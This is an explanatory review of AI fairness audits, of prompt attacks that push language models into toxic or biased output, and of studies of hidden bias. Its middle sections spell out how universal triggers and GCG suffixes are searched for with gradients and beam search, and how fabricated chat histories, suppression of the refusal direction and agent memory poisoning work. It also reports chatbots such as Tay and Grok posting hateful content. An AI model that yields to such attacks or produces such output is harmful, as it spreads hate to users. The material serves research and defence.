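In a test on COMPAS with a linear model and 40% corruption, the company falsified an average of 41.4 answers, but only 6.2 errors remained after the vote. The error in the estimated gap rose from 0.019 to 0.021, and the company did not conceal its bias in any of the five runs. Ajarra and Basu compared this with an audit that reconstructs the whole model from its answers. That audit was exact when the company was honest, but under attack its error rose to 0.074 and the company concealed its bias 20% of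 the time. Reconstruction discards every model that contradicts an answer, so one false answer can permanently eliminate the true model. If the 20% also comes from five runs, it reflects a single failure, which is weak evidence of how often each method fails.

The guarantee also assumes that every question, including the most damaging, is more likely to get a true answer than a false one. If a company lied whenever the truth would hurt it, its false answers would win the vote on those questions. Slack's disguised model would defeat the method this way if it could recognise the audit queries.

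### Checking answers against a secret

An auditor needs information that a company lacks to catch it lying consistently. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose using a private set of records with known correct answers in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor suspects the company if its answers are wrong more often than a good model's would be. The records must stay private because a company that knew them could choose answers that looked both fair and accurate.

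In experiments, companies could conceal fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to detect smiles in photos, larger audits of up to 5,000 records reduced the gap they could conceal to almost nothing. On three harder tests, including predicting employment from census data, companies could hide some bias at every audit size. Models make many mistakes on hard tasks even when companies report their outputs honestly, so a dishonest company can pass off its lies as ordinary errors.

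Godinot and colleagues keep the audited cases secret from the company. The company labels a long list of people, and the auditor uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method, to read some of the answers without revealing which ones. The auditor also includes check cases whose answers they already know from another source. For race on COMPAS, Godinot and colleagues calculate that this raises the number of answers the company would have to change from 39 to 156, and the chance of catching the company with 50 check cases from 68% to 90%.

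Most of that improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The 39 changes hide half the gap, while the 156 remove all of it to give the company a safety margin against an unlucky sample. A company that hid only half the gap across the list would change 78 of 2,778 answers, the same 2.8% as before. The chance of catching it would still be 68%, although the company would risk failing the audit. The company is also harder to catch when one group is small. On a dataset of tweets where the smaller group made up 8% of the list, 50 check cases would catch it less than 3% of the time.

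### What access does the auditor need?

| What the auditor wants to establish | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Past decisions met a fairness limit | Complete decision records, with each person's group |
| The answers contain no large lies | Queries, and private records with known correct answers |
| The company did not tailor its answers to the audited cases | A full list of labelled cases, the company's cooperation with the retrieval method, and check cases |
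| The estimated gap is right despite some false answers | Comparison queries, a pool of records from each group, a suitable set of candidate rules, and a limit on the rate of false answers |
| The model itself has a small gap on the auditor's data | The model, or a way to run it without the company's interference |
| The model in use is the one that passed | Cryptographic proofs or secure hardware while the model is in use |

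*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for white-box access when the stakes justify closer scrutiny. It also describes arrangements that let auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it, which would address companies' fear of theft. But a company could still show the auditor one model and deploy another. Cryptographic proofs can address this, though Godinot and colleagues note that such proofs need the company's cooperation and can require heavy computation. Secure hardware is another option, but it requires trust in the manufacturer.

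Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that differ widely in fairness, so the data alone cannot show that a model is fair. But if an audit finds a fairness gap, an auditor with access to the data can look for poisoned records that might have caused it.

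## How do crafted prompts make language models produce toxic text?

Anyone who can send a chatbot messages can attempt a prompt attack, and the simplest attacks need no technical skill. In two well-known cases, nine years apart, members of the public got chatbots to post hateful messages just by talking to them, and in both cases the company behind the chatbot had made this easy.

### Tay and Grok

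In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot meant to learn from the people it talked to on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that pranksters started several offensive conversations with it. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist tweets, and Microsoft shut it down. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack", which he did not explain.

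Users could make Tay produce hateful text by giving it such text to learn from, which is a form of poisoning. According to Neowin, they could also simply tell Tay to repeat whatever they had written. Microsoft chose badly in including that feature, but a repeated insult isn't evidence that the model had learned anything.

Microsoft's experience in China may have misled it. It already ran a similar chatbot there, XiaoIce, with 40 million followers. Vanian notes that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried the same thing.

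Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. In one episode that CBS News described, Grok made an antisemitic remark about a surname, users asked it to explain, and one then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the supposed problem. Musk said afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

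xAI put the blame on its own update. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported that the update was active for 16 hours and led Grok to draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones. New instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI says it identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones cause the behaviour. A chatbot that matches the tone of a hateful thread will write hateful replies.

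Both explanations can be true, but the instructions probably mattered more, because Grok made the remark about the surname before anyone asked the leading question.

Earlier, in May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. An insider who can edit these instructions has more access than a user and can affect every user at once. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence in the system prompt can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

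### Telling an attack from an ordinary prompt

A language model can produce toxic text without being attacked. If someone asks it to continue an abusive passage, more abuse is a reasonable prediction. To show that a crafted prompt increases toxicity, researchers have to compare its output with the output from the same request without the crafted part.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, build this comparison into their measure:

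added success = (success rate with the trigger) − (success rate without it)

They count negative values as zero. The correction can be large because some models give harmful responses even without a trigger. In five safety tests, the open model Koala-7B did so for about 20% of requests and Vicuna-7B for about 12%, while the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 never did. A 20% attack success rate on Koala might therefore mean that the attack had no effect, while the same rate on Llama 2 would be entirely due to the attack.

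### Searching for a universal trigger

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) automated the search for harmful prompts. They looked for a short string that would make an unpoisoned GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user typed after it.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The trigger had six tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 50,000, so there are roughly 10^28 possible triggers, far too many to test. The search needs a way to score triggers and a fast way to find better ones.

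The score comes from a set of target texts of the kind the attacker wants. For a trigger t, the attacker tries to minimise

loss(t) = average over target texts y of Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the target text, given the trigger and the target text so far. The loss falls as these probabilities rise. A trigger that makes the target texts more likely tends to make similar texts more likely too, so the attack can work without the model reproducing any target text.

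Wallace and colleagues first used racist tweets as targets and placed other tweets after the trigger to represent users' messages. They later found that thirty racist sentences, with an average length of ten, worked about as well without any sample messages, so an attacker needs very little data.

To find better triggers, the attacker uses the model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which it represents tokens. If e is the embedding of one trigger token, g is the gradient of the loss at that embedding, and e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

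estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The formula is a linear approximation, which treats the loss as if its slope stayed the same between the two tokens. It lets the attacker rank the whole vocabulary from one gradient, without running the model once for each token.

A harmless example with two-number embeddings shows the method and its weakness. Suppose an experimenter wants a model to write about the sea, and the current trigger token is "table", with embedding (1, 1). Let the true loss for an embedding (x, y) be (x − 2)² + y²/2, so the gradient at "table" is (−2, 1).

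| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "table" | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pebble | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | −5 | −0.5 |
| lantern | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | −3 | −1.5 |
| spoon | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | −2 | −1.0 |
| carpet | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) | +3 | +4.5 |

The estimate ranks "pebble" first, but "lantern" is the best replacement. Going by the slope at "table", a larger first number is always better, but the true loss starts rising again once that number passes 2. The experimenter therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens and picks "lantern". The word has no obvious link to the sea because the search selects tokens only by their loss, which is also why real triggers often look like nonsense.

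Choosing the best token for each position separately can also go wrong, because a token's effect depends on the tokens around it. Wallace and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions at once. With the settings they give as examples, one pass works like this:

1. Start with a trigger made of one repeated common token.
2. Try the 20 best-ranked replacements in the first position, and keep the 5 triggers with the lowest true loss.
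3. For each of those 5, try 20 replacements in the second position. Keep the best 5 of the resulting 100 triggers.
4. Continue to the last position.

For six positions, this takes 20 + 5 × 100 = 520 tests of whole triggers. The attacker repeats the pass until the loss stops improving.

The researchers ran the search on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Of 100 texts the model generated from the trigger, 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger includes the name of a racial group, but when the researchers gave the model only that name, just 2 of 100 texts were explicitly racist. The trigger also worked when other groups' names replaced the original one.

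The same trigger worked on a larger GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which produced explicit racism 58% of the time and wrote more fluently. Neither model had the kind of safety training that chatbots now get. Wallace and colleagues also repeated some searches from different starting points and reached similar losses each time, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers and that blocking one would not help much.

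### What makes the nonsense work?

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) reordered the four words of that trigger. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders still produced coherent racist text.

Whether the trigger worked depended mostly on the position of one word, the group's name. Five of the six orders that put the name last worked, compared with one of the other 18. When the name came last, the order of the other three words made little difference.

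Those other words did matter, however. Deleting them one at a time from the left made racist output less frequent, and the group's name alone did not trigger it. When Subhash and colleagues replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five led to problematic text.

Subhash and colleagues suggest that a trigger acts as a compressed substitute for the target texts. In GPT-2's internal representation, one trigger lay close to racist sentences and further from positive sentences about the same groups. But triggers meant to produce claims against vaccination or in favour of a flat Earth each lay close to sentences on both sides of the question, and the model sometimes argued for the opposite view. Those triggers seem to have captured the topic better than the opinion. The researchers analysed only one trigger word by word, and warn that the result may not apply to others.

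### Triggers that read like conversation

A string of unrelated tokens is easy to spot, for example by its *perplexity*, which is much higher than that of ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a language model would have to choose between at each step.

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, tried to make attacks that fit into a conversation. Their first method adds the trigger's own probability to the objective, so the search favours tokens that plausibly follow one another. Their second method uses the search only to find single words:

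1. Collect many one-word triggers.
2. Give each word to a dialogue model along with the conversation so far, and have the model write the next message.
3. Score the messages with toxicity classifiers and send the most toxic one.

The table shows the average perplexity of the attacks, as measured with GPT-2.

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original universal trigger | about 10,000,000 |
| Trigger chosen partly for fluency | about 10,000 |
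| Message written from a one-word trigger | about 160 |
| Conversation without an attack | about 39 |

The researchers used the chatbot DialoGPT to generate 100 conversations of ten turns each, with the attack in the third turn. Half began with neutral topics and half with Reddit posts. For each of the three attacks, people judged the next reply toxic in around 20% of cases. The one-word method made the attack much more natural without making it noticeably less effective.

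The paper's title calls these triggers imperceptible, which describes their fluency better than their content. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried sending the least toxic message instead of the most toxic one, and that version worked worst. The strongest attack partly consists of sending the model abusive messages and getting abuse back. A filter for nonsense text would probably miss it, but checking users' messages for toxicity might catch it.

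Mehrabi and colleagues point out that ordinary users can also send natural triggers without meaning to provoke toxic text. A developer who tests only for nonsense strings would miss the prompts that real users are most likely to type.

More recent work on readable triggers has a similar problem. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Its search keeps only certain patterns of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and penalises high perplexity. The resulting phrases cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. However, the phrases are strongly negative, and simply repeating one plain negative word three times cut accuracy to 38%. It is reasonable for a classifier to treat insults as a sign of a bad review. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by banning words with an obvious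 sentiment from their triggers.

### Suffixes against safety-trained models

Chatbots became harder to attack once developers trained them to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues adapted the trigger search to these models. Their method, *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request.

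The main change is that the attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, and so no longer needs examples of the harmful content. A language model writes each token to fit what it has already written, so once it has started to comply, it tends to continue.

Meade and colleagues describe the search and use the same settings, with a 20-token suffix. At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist 256 replacements for each position, which gives 5,120 single-token changes. The attacker tests 512 of these on the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Searching with several harmful requests at once makes it more likely that the suffix will also work on requests not used in the search.

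This attack can produce toxic text if the attacker requests it, but most tests use requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for building weapons. The success rates in those tests are a weaker guide to how often the attack would produce hate speech, because a model's training may make it better at refusing one kind of request than the other.

### Do triggers transfer between models?

Gradient searches need a model's parameters, which companies keep secret for their best models. The threat to those models therefore depends on *transfer*, which means that a trigger found on one model also works on another. Early evidence suggested that triggers could transfer. The GPT-2 trigger worked on a larger GPT-2, and Subhash and colleagues found that it also worked unchanged on Meta's OPT-350M. Zou and colleagues reported transfer from open models to commercial chatbots.

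Meade and colleagues tested this more widely, on 13 open models. They ran the GCG search three times on each of three sets of source models, then tried the resulting suffixes on other models. Some transferred to models such as MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. But the average increase in attack success was zero on one model from each of three safety-trained families (Llama 2, Gemma and Starling).

Searching for suffixes directly on safety-trained models didn't solve the problem. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even suffixes designed for the larger model raised its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, or one extra harmful answer per suffix in a test of 25 requests.

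The kind of safety training seemed to matter. The robust models had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, a process called preference optimisation, while other models had only learned to imitate good answers, including refusals. The models trained only by imitation looked fairly safe on ordinary requests, but the search broke them in fewer steps, and suffixes from other models worked on them more often. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model can resist an attack.

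These results refute the claim that GCG reliably finds suffixes that work on most other models, but they don't rule out transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little to GPT-4. They also limited each search to 24 hours, and a failed search can't prove that no trigger exists.

### Perturbed images

Some language models also accept pictures, which are easier for an attacker to manipulate than text. Pixel values can change gradually, so the attacker can use projected gradient descent, as in the attacks on face classifiers, instead of ranking token replacements and then testing them. The attacker can also adjust more values, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, whereas the GPT-2 trigger had six tokens.

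In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Huang and colleagues altered a picture to make a vision-language model more likely to write sentences from a small collection of derogatory texts. The objective is much like that of the GPT-2 trigger, but the attack changes pixels instead of tokens. A single altered picture worked with many different text prompts, and it also made the model follow harmful instructions on subjects that the derogatory texts did not cover.

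The wider effect is more worrying because it suggests that the picture weakened the model's general tendency to refuse. A text filter that checked only what the user typed would also miss the attack.

### Prompt attacks in 2026

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. In a September review, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, and ran nine of the attacks on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters). They used each attack to try to make the model comply with the same 50 harmful requests. The table shows the results for seven of the nine attacks on the model with no added defence.

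| Attack | How it makes the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable prompts by genetic search | 76% |
| CodeChameleon | Encrypts the request and presents it as code | 62% |
| DeepInception | Places the request inside nested fictional scenes | 42% |
| TAP | Explores a tree of rewritten prompts and drops the weak branches | 40% |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | 40% |
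| PAIR | Refines a prompt over repeated attempts | 22% |
| GCG | Adds a suffix found with gradients | 0% |

The nonsense suffix, once a leading method, is now the weakest in the table, and readable prompts work best. This fits the earlier finding that preference-trained models resist GCG. However, with zero successes in 50 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The experiment also did not include later versions of GCG, which use better targets and search steps.

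A model that refuses most plain harmful requests can still be vulnerable to attacks. In a separate test without jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 gave harmful help on only 2.5% of harmful prompts, and Qwen3.5 (4 billion parameters) on 3.7%. The nine attacks succeeded against Llama 34% of the time on average. The two tests used different requests, which may explain some of the difference, but the attacks probably explain most of it.

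This evidence is only indirect for toxic text, because Mia and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer gave meaningful help with a harmful request, such as instructions or code. A hateful rant without such help might not count. Both models are also small, so the rates may be very different for the largest commercial systems.

The review also covers *agents*, which are language models that plan, use tools and keep a memory between tasks. An attacker can reach an agent through any text it reads, including web pages and messages from other agents. One attack, MINJA, uses ordinary queries to place misleading content in an agent's memory, where it can influence later conversations. Tay had a similar weakness, although MINJA does not change the model's parameters.

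In the tests, the agent retrieved the planted content every time, but harmful final answers rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%. Those percentages match 7 and 9 out of 52 requests, so the difference could easily be chance. Another attack, TRACE, which targets planning, raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, while harmful final answers fell from 13.5% to 11.5%. The final answer is the right thing to measure for a chatbot that shows only that answer to one user, but an agent that can post to social media while it works could publish something hateful before it gives a final answer.

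## Do safety-trained chat models still hold prejudices that attacks bring out?

When a crafted prompt gets a chatbot to insult an ethnic group, the insult may reflect an association the model learned in training, or the prompt may have supplied it. A learned association could also affect the model's behaviour when nobody is attacking it, such as when an employer uses it to compare job applicants. If only a crafted prompt can produce the insult, the problem is mainly how to stop attackers.

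Refusals make it hard to tell whether a model has lost a prejudice or only stopped expressing it. Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions that invite a stereotype. The model declines 980, gives 18 stereotyped answers and gives 2 that go against the stereotype. Stereotyped answers are then 1.8% of all replies but 90% of the answers it gave. The 1.8% is how often users asking such questions would see a stereotype. The 90% is only weak evidence of how the model would answer if it stopped refusing, because the 20 questions it answered may differ from the 980 it declined.

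Many questions in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, give no evidence about who did what, so the correct answer is to decline by saying that nobody can tell. An unprejudiced model would do this, but so would a prejudiced one that had learned to be careful. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 declined 98% of BBQ questions, which fits either explanation. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that training small models on refusals can teach them to pick the "decline" option wherever a test offers one, and concluded that scores on such tests are not evidence about stereotyping in free text.

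### A conversation that never happened

A chatbot has no memory between messages, so with many commercial models the user's software resends the whole conversation each time. This lets a user invent earlier replies and attribute them to the model. In *CoBia*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner (2025) used this to make 11 models appear to have already said something prejudiced. They collected 2,841 pairs of a social group and a negative trait from three existing stereotype datasets, covering 112 groups.

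Each fabricated conversation makes it look as if the model has listed traits of a group, most of them positive and two negative, and then answered questions about some of them. The final question asks the model to explain the link between the group and a negative trait. The model passes if it responds by rejecting the claim it appears to have made.

The table gives the percentage of replies that two automated judges marked as biased, averaged over six categories such as race and gender. The main judge is a language model instructed to spot bias, and the second is Granite Guardian, an IBM model that detects risky content.

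| Model | Main judge: direct question | Main judge: fabricated history | Second judge: direct question | Second judge: fabricated history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 77% | 13% | 34% |
| Command R 35B | 18% | 75% | 6% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 57% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 31% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V2 16B | 17% | 18% | 6% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2% | 16% | 1% | 6% |

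Both judges found more bias after the fabricated history in every row, but they disagreed widely about how much. The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The second judge barely agreed with human annotators (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People who used the main judge's instructions agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54. Other papers also report problems with automated judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that weak judges inflate the apparent success of many attacks, and *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes judges reporting bias because a text contains typing errors.

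Llama 3.3 70B's top score needs further caution because the same model was the main judge and wrote the positive traits and explanations used in the fabricated replies. It was therefore continuing a conversation partly in its own words and then marking the result. These advantages can't fully explain the score, since Command R scored almost as high without either.

DeepSeek's small change doesn't show robustness, because Nikeghbal and colleagues found that it often failed to follow the instructions and gave long, vague replies, which the judges tended to pass. Gemma looks more resistant, but a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to ignore its rules raised its rate to 65% according to the main judge. Some of the replies counted in that figure may have been merely rude, because the researchers noticed that this jailbreak often produced offensive language that was not aimed at the group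 in question.

The high scores may not reflect prejudice. The final question assumes that the trait belongs to the group and asks for an explanation, and agreeing is consistent with the model's earlier replies. A model that tends strongly to agree could therefore score highly even if it had learned nothing about the group. But scores were highest for national origin and generally lower for race, religion and sexual orientation, so the models did not agree equally with everything. That pattern could come from stronger stereotypes about nationalities or from weaker safety training on them. Nikeghbal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They say that their figures are signals from a stress test and do not estimate how often users would see such replies.

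### Switching off refusals inside the model

Himelstein and colleagues tried to avoid leading prompts. Their Silenced Bias Benchmark asks plain questions and suppresses the model's refusals by altering its internal activity. Earlier research had found that this activity shifts in a characteristic direction when a language model is about to refuse. Researchers with white-box access can estimate that direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, then remove it while the model answers.

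Each of the benchmark's 4,800 questions asks the model to pick which of ten groups best fits a description. The questions combine 30 descriptions, 16 categories such as nationality and religion, and 10 ways of wording the question. The descriptions are split equally between positive (a strong job candidate), negative (a healthcare scammer) and neutral (a person who takes walks). The groups are listed in random order.

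A perfectly fair model, by the benchmark's definition, picks each group 10% of the time. One measure of unfairness extends the demographic parity gap to ten groups:

gap = (share of the most-picked group) − (share of the least-picked group)

The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses all ten shares:

KL = Σ p(g) × log( p(g) / 0.1 )

p(g) is the share of answers that name group g. Suppose one model names a single group 55% of the time and each of nine others 5% of the time, while a second model names two groups 50% of the time each and never names the other eight. The gap is 0.50 for both models, but KL, using natural logarithms, is 0.63 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

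Suppression raised the share of questions that got at least one valid answer over repeated attempts from 20% to 100% for Llama 2 7B and from 13% to 94% for Qwen 14B. The answers were heavily skewed towards particular groups. After suppression, Qwen 14B picked Muslims disproportionately often when asked about terrorism. Llama 3.1 8B named Black people in 56% of its answers about likely reoffenders and Americans in 91% of its answers about strong job candidates.

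However, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one valid answer to 92% of the questions without any suppression. Its refusals hid much less than Llama 2's did, so its striking examples are weak evidence that refusals conceal bias, and the older models provide better evidence.

Himelstein and colleagues ran three checks on whether suppression creates the bias that it appears to uncover.

The researchers calculated the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. They used a language model to check these requests for social bias and it detected none, so the direction is unlikely to carry a particular stereotype. Removing refusals could still have side effects, because it might also remove caution that normally stops the model from guessing.

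Llama 2 7B processed question-and-answer pairs with nothing suppressed. Half the answers were ones the model had favoured after suppression, and half were not. The two kinds produced clearly separate patterns of activity in the model. But the favoured answers name different groups from the others, so the different words could explain some of the separation.

Suppression hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's bias scores on BBQ, an existing test. The score for appearance, for example, went from 15.5 to 15.1. But suppression also hardly changed how often the model refused to answer ambiguous questions, which fell only from 73% to 69%. When the researchers removed the option to decline, refusals fell from 69% to 37% and more extreme biases appeared. The dispute is about this last case, and these scores can't show whether those biases were there before.

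Himelstein and colleagues also tested the rival method by running a search for a universal jailbreak suffix twice on the same data and using each suffix on the benchmark. The two suffixes overcame refusals about equally often but produced visibly different gaps between groups. If a suffix only uncovered a fixed bias, the gaps should have matched, so they conclude that jailbreaks induce biases of their own. This is the most direct experimental evidence in the dispute, though it covers one kind of attack.

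They report that suppression gives more consistent results, with different estimates of the refusal direction leading to similar answers. This is an easier test of consistency, because each estimate used 128 harmful requests drawn from the same 256. Any two estimates therefore share about half their requests and should resemble each other much more than two separately found suffixes do.

### Forced choices and false science

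Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of attacks. Their dataset, CLEAR-Bias, has 200 plain prompts on ten categories of bias, three of which combine two traits, such as gender and ethnicity. It also has 4,200 jailbreak prompts, made by applying seven kinds of jailbreak, in three versions each, to every plain prompt. The researchers first tested each model with the plain prompts, then attacked it on the categories where it seemed safe.

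No model resisted every attack. Translating the prompt into a language with little training data worked across model families, and so did forbidding the model to use the wording of refusals. Biases about age, disability and combinations of traits were among the most prominent. Newer model generations were slightly safer than older ones, and models adapted for medicine tended to be less safe than the general models they came from.

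Every CLEAR-Bias prompt offers two groups to choose from, so a model that stops refusing has to name one. Cantini and colleagues partly account for this by counting stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices separately. A model that complies with the prompts but has no prejudice should make each kind of choice about equally often, so a lean towards the stereotype is better evidence of a learned association than a drop in refusals.

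The choice of test also changes which model looks worst. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared four forced-choice procedures, one in the style of CLEAR-Bias, with any "unknown" option removed. A model's rank changed by up to four places depending on the procedure. The two least similar procedures had a rank correlation of 0.43. Assuming no ties, this means they ranked about 71% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

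Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, tried to persuade models with a research summary that misrepresented stereotypes as beneficial, then told them to continue a conversation in a clearly biased way. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (neutral) to 4 (extreme bias). GPT-4o scored 0 without the summary and 1.71 with it, and Gemini scored 3.26 with it. Summaries of papers that a language model had invented raised GPT-4o's score to 2.56.

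Removing the names of authors and journals made GPT-4o less biased, which suggests that the appearance of authority contributed to the bias. Rewriting the summary in simple language made the model slightly more biased, so the effect did not depend on scientific style. In longer conversations, bias grew from turn to turn.

These scores are weak evidence about whether the models are prejudiced. The prompt includes an instruction to give a biased reply, and a model with no preference between groups could follow it, just as it could write dialogue for a bigoted character in a novel. Ge and colleagues instead measured how easily a false argument overcomes a refusal, which is still useful to know.

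### Bias without an attack

The best evidence that models treat groups differently comes from a study that used no jailbreak. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic requests in versions that differ only in the group named. In one request, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to split the shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the founder making the request when he was a man, and an equal third when she was a woman.

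The CAB benchmark has 407 such questions about sex, race and religion. The model answers each version three times, and a judge compares all the answers. The judge scores the bias from 1 (none) to 5 (strong) and also rates whether the group was relevant to the request, whether the model openly discussed the bias, and whether it refused. Relevance, open discussion and refusal all lower the combined score. If the group is irrelevant to the request, an answer with a bias of 4 keeps that score when the model says nothing about the bias, but drops to 0.8 when the model fully acknowledges it. This prevents the judge from treating a warning about a stereotype as an example of one.

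The next table gives the average bias score before those deductions.

| Model | Sex | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Grok 4 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.60 |

All of these are near the bottom of the scale. Staab and colleagues also report that more than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of nine models. The rate for a single model can be much lower, because a question counts if any of the nine gives a biased answer. If each model independently gave biased answers to 11% of the questions, at least one would do so on 65% of them.

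Even these low scores overstate the bias in everyday use, because an automated search rewrote the questions over many rounds to draw biased answers from six other models. People then filtered the results. When the researchers replaced the explicit mention of a group with a first name typical of that group, the combined scores fell by about 40%. Much of the remaining bias is also milder than the hateful claims in CoBia. For bias based on sex, the most common kinds were differences in tone and assumptions about taste and roles.

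Still, CAB avoids the main objections to the attack studies, because the user doesn't suggest a stereotype, demand a choice between groups or pretend that the model has already agreed to something. Any difference between the answers must therefore come from how the model responds to the group or from random variation, which the repeated answers reduce.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

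*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much bias a forced comparison adds. It gave 19 open models the same content in two forms. One asks about a single group, for example whether a school should hire Mary. The other asks for a choice between two, such as Mary or James. None of the main questions contains enough information for a correct answer.

The table shows results for one of their datasets, RedditBias, in which the model rates how unusual a statement is. Each statement either matches or reverses a gender stereotype. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype. The first column gives the size of the preference without its direction.

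| Model | One statement at a time | Forced comparison | Comparison without step-by-step reasoning | Comparison, told to answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that asking a model to compare people exposes latent discrimination that asking about each person separately misses. They could be right about this and still overstate how much the model discriminates. Suppose a model rates James 5.1 out of 10 as a candidate and Mary 5.0, and recommends anyone above 4. Asked about them separately, it recommends both, so the measured gap is 0. Asked to compare them, it picks James every time, so the gap is 1, the largest possible, even though their ratings differ by only 0.1.

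The results also depend on the content of the question. A model that calls a reversed stereotype "more unusual" may be describing what people commonly say without endorsing it. When the task was to give someone an advantage, most models favoured women, and Llama 3.1 70B did so about 89% of the time. This is unequal treatment, but it is not the traditional prejudice that a hidden-bias account would predict.

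The last column of the table weakens the study's claim that most models cannot answer randomly. The two newest models came close to an even split on RedditBias when told to answer randomly, so their preference there was not fixed. But the older Llama kept most of its preference.

When given a "prefer not to answer" option, Qwen 3.5 chose it 99% of the time in comparisons based on BBQ, but only 22% of the time on RedditBias. When it did choose a side on RedditBias, the preference rose to 0.82, so declining on that dataset did not mean having no preference. The difference between single questions and comparisons disappeared when the text contained enough evidence to settle the question.

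Step-by-step reasoning increased the preferences in these comparisons, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it reduced some biases in a word-association test, in which a model pairs words with groups. Reasoning may help a model detect a stereotype in one task and produce justifications for a choice in another.

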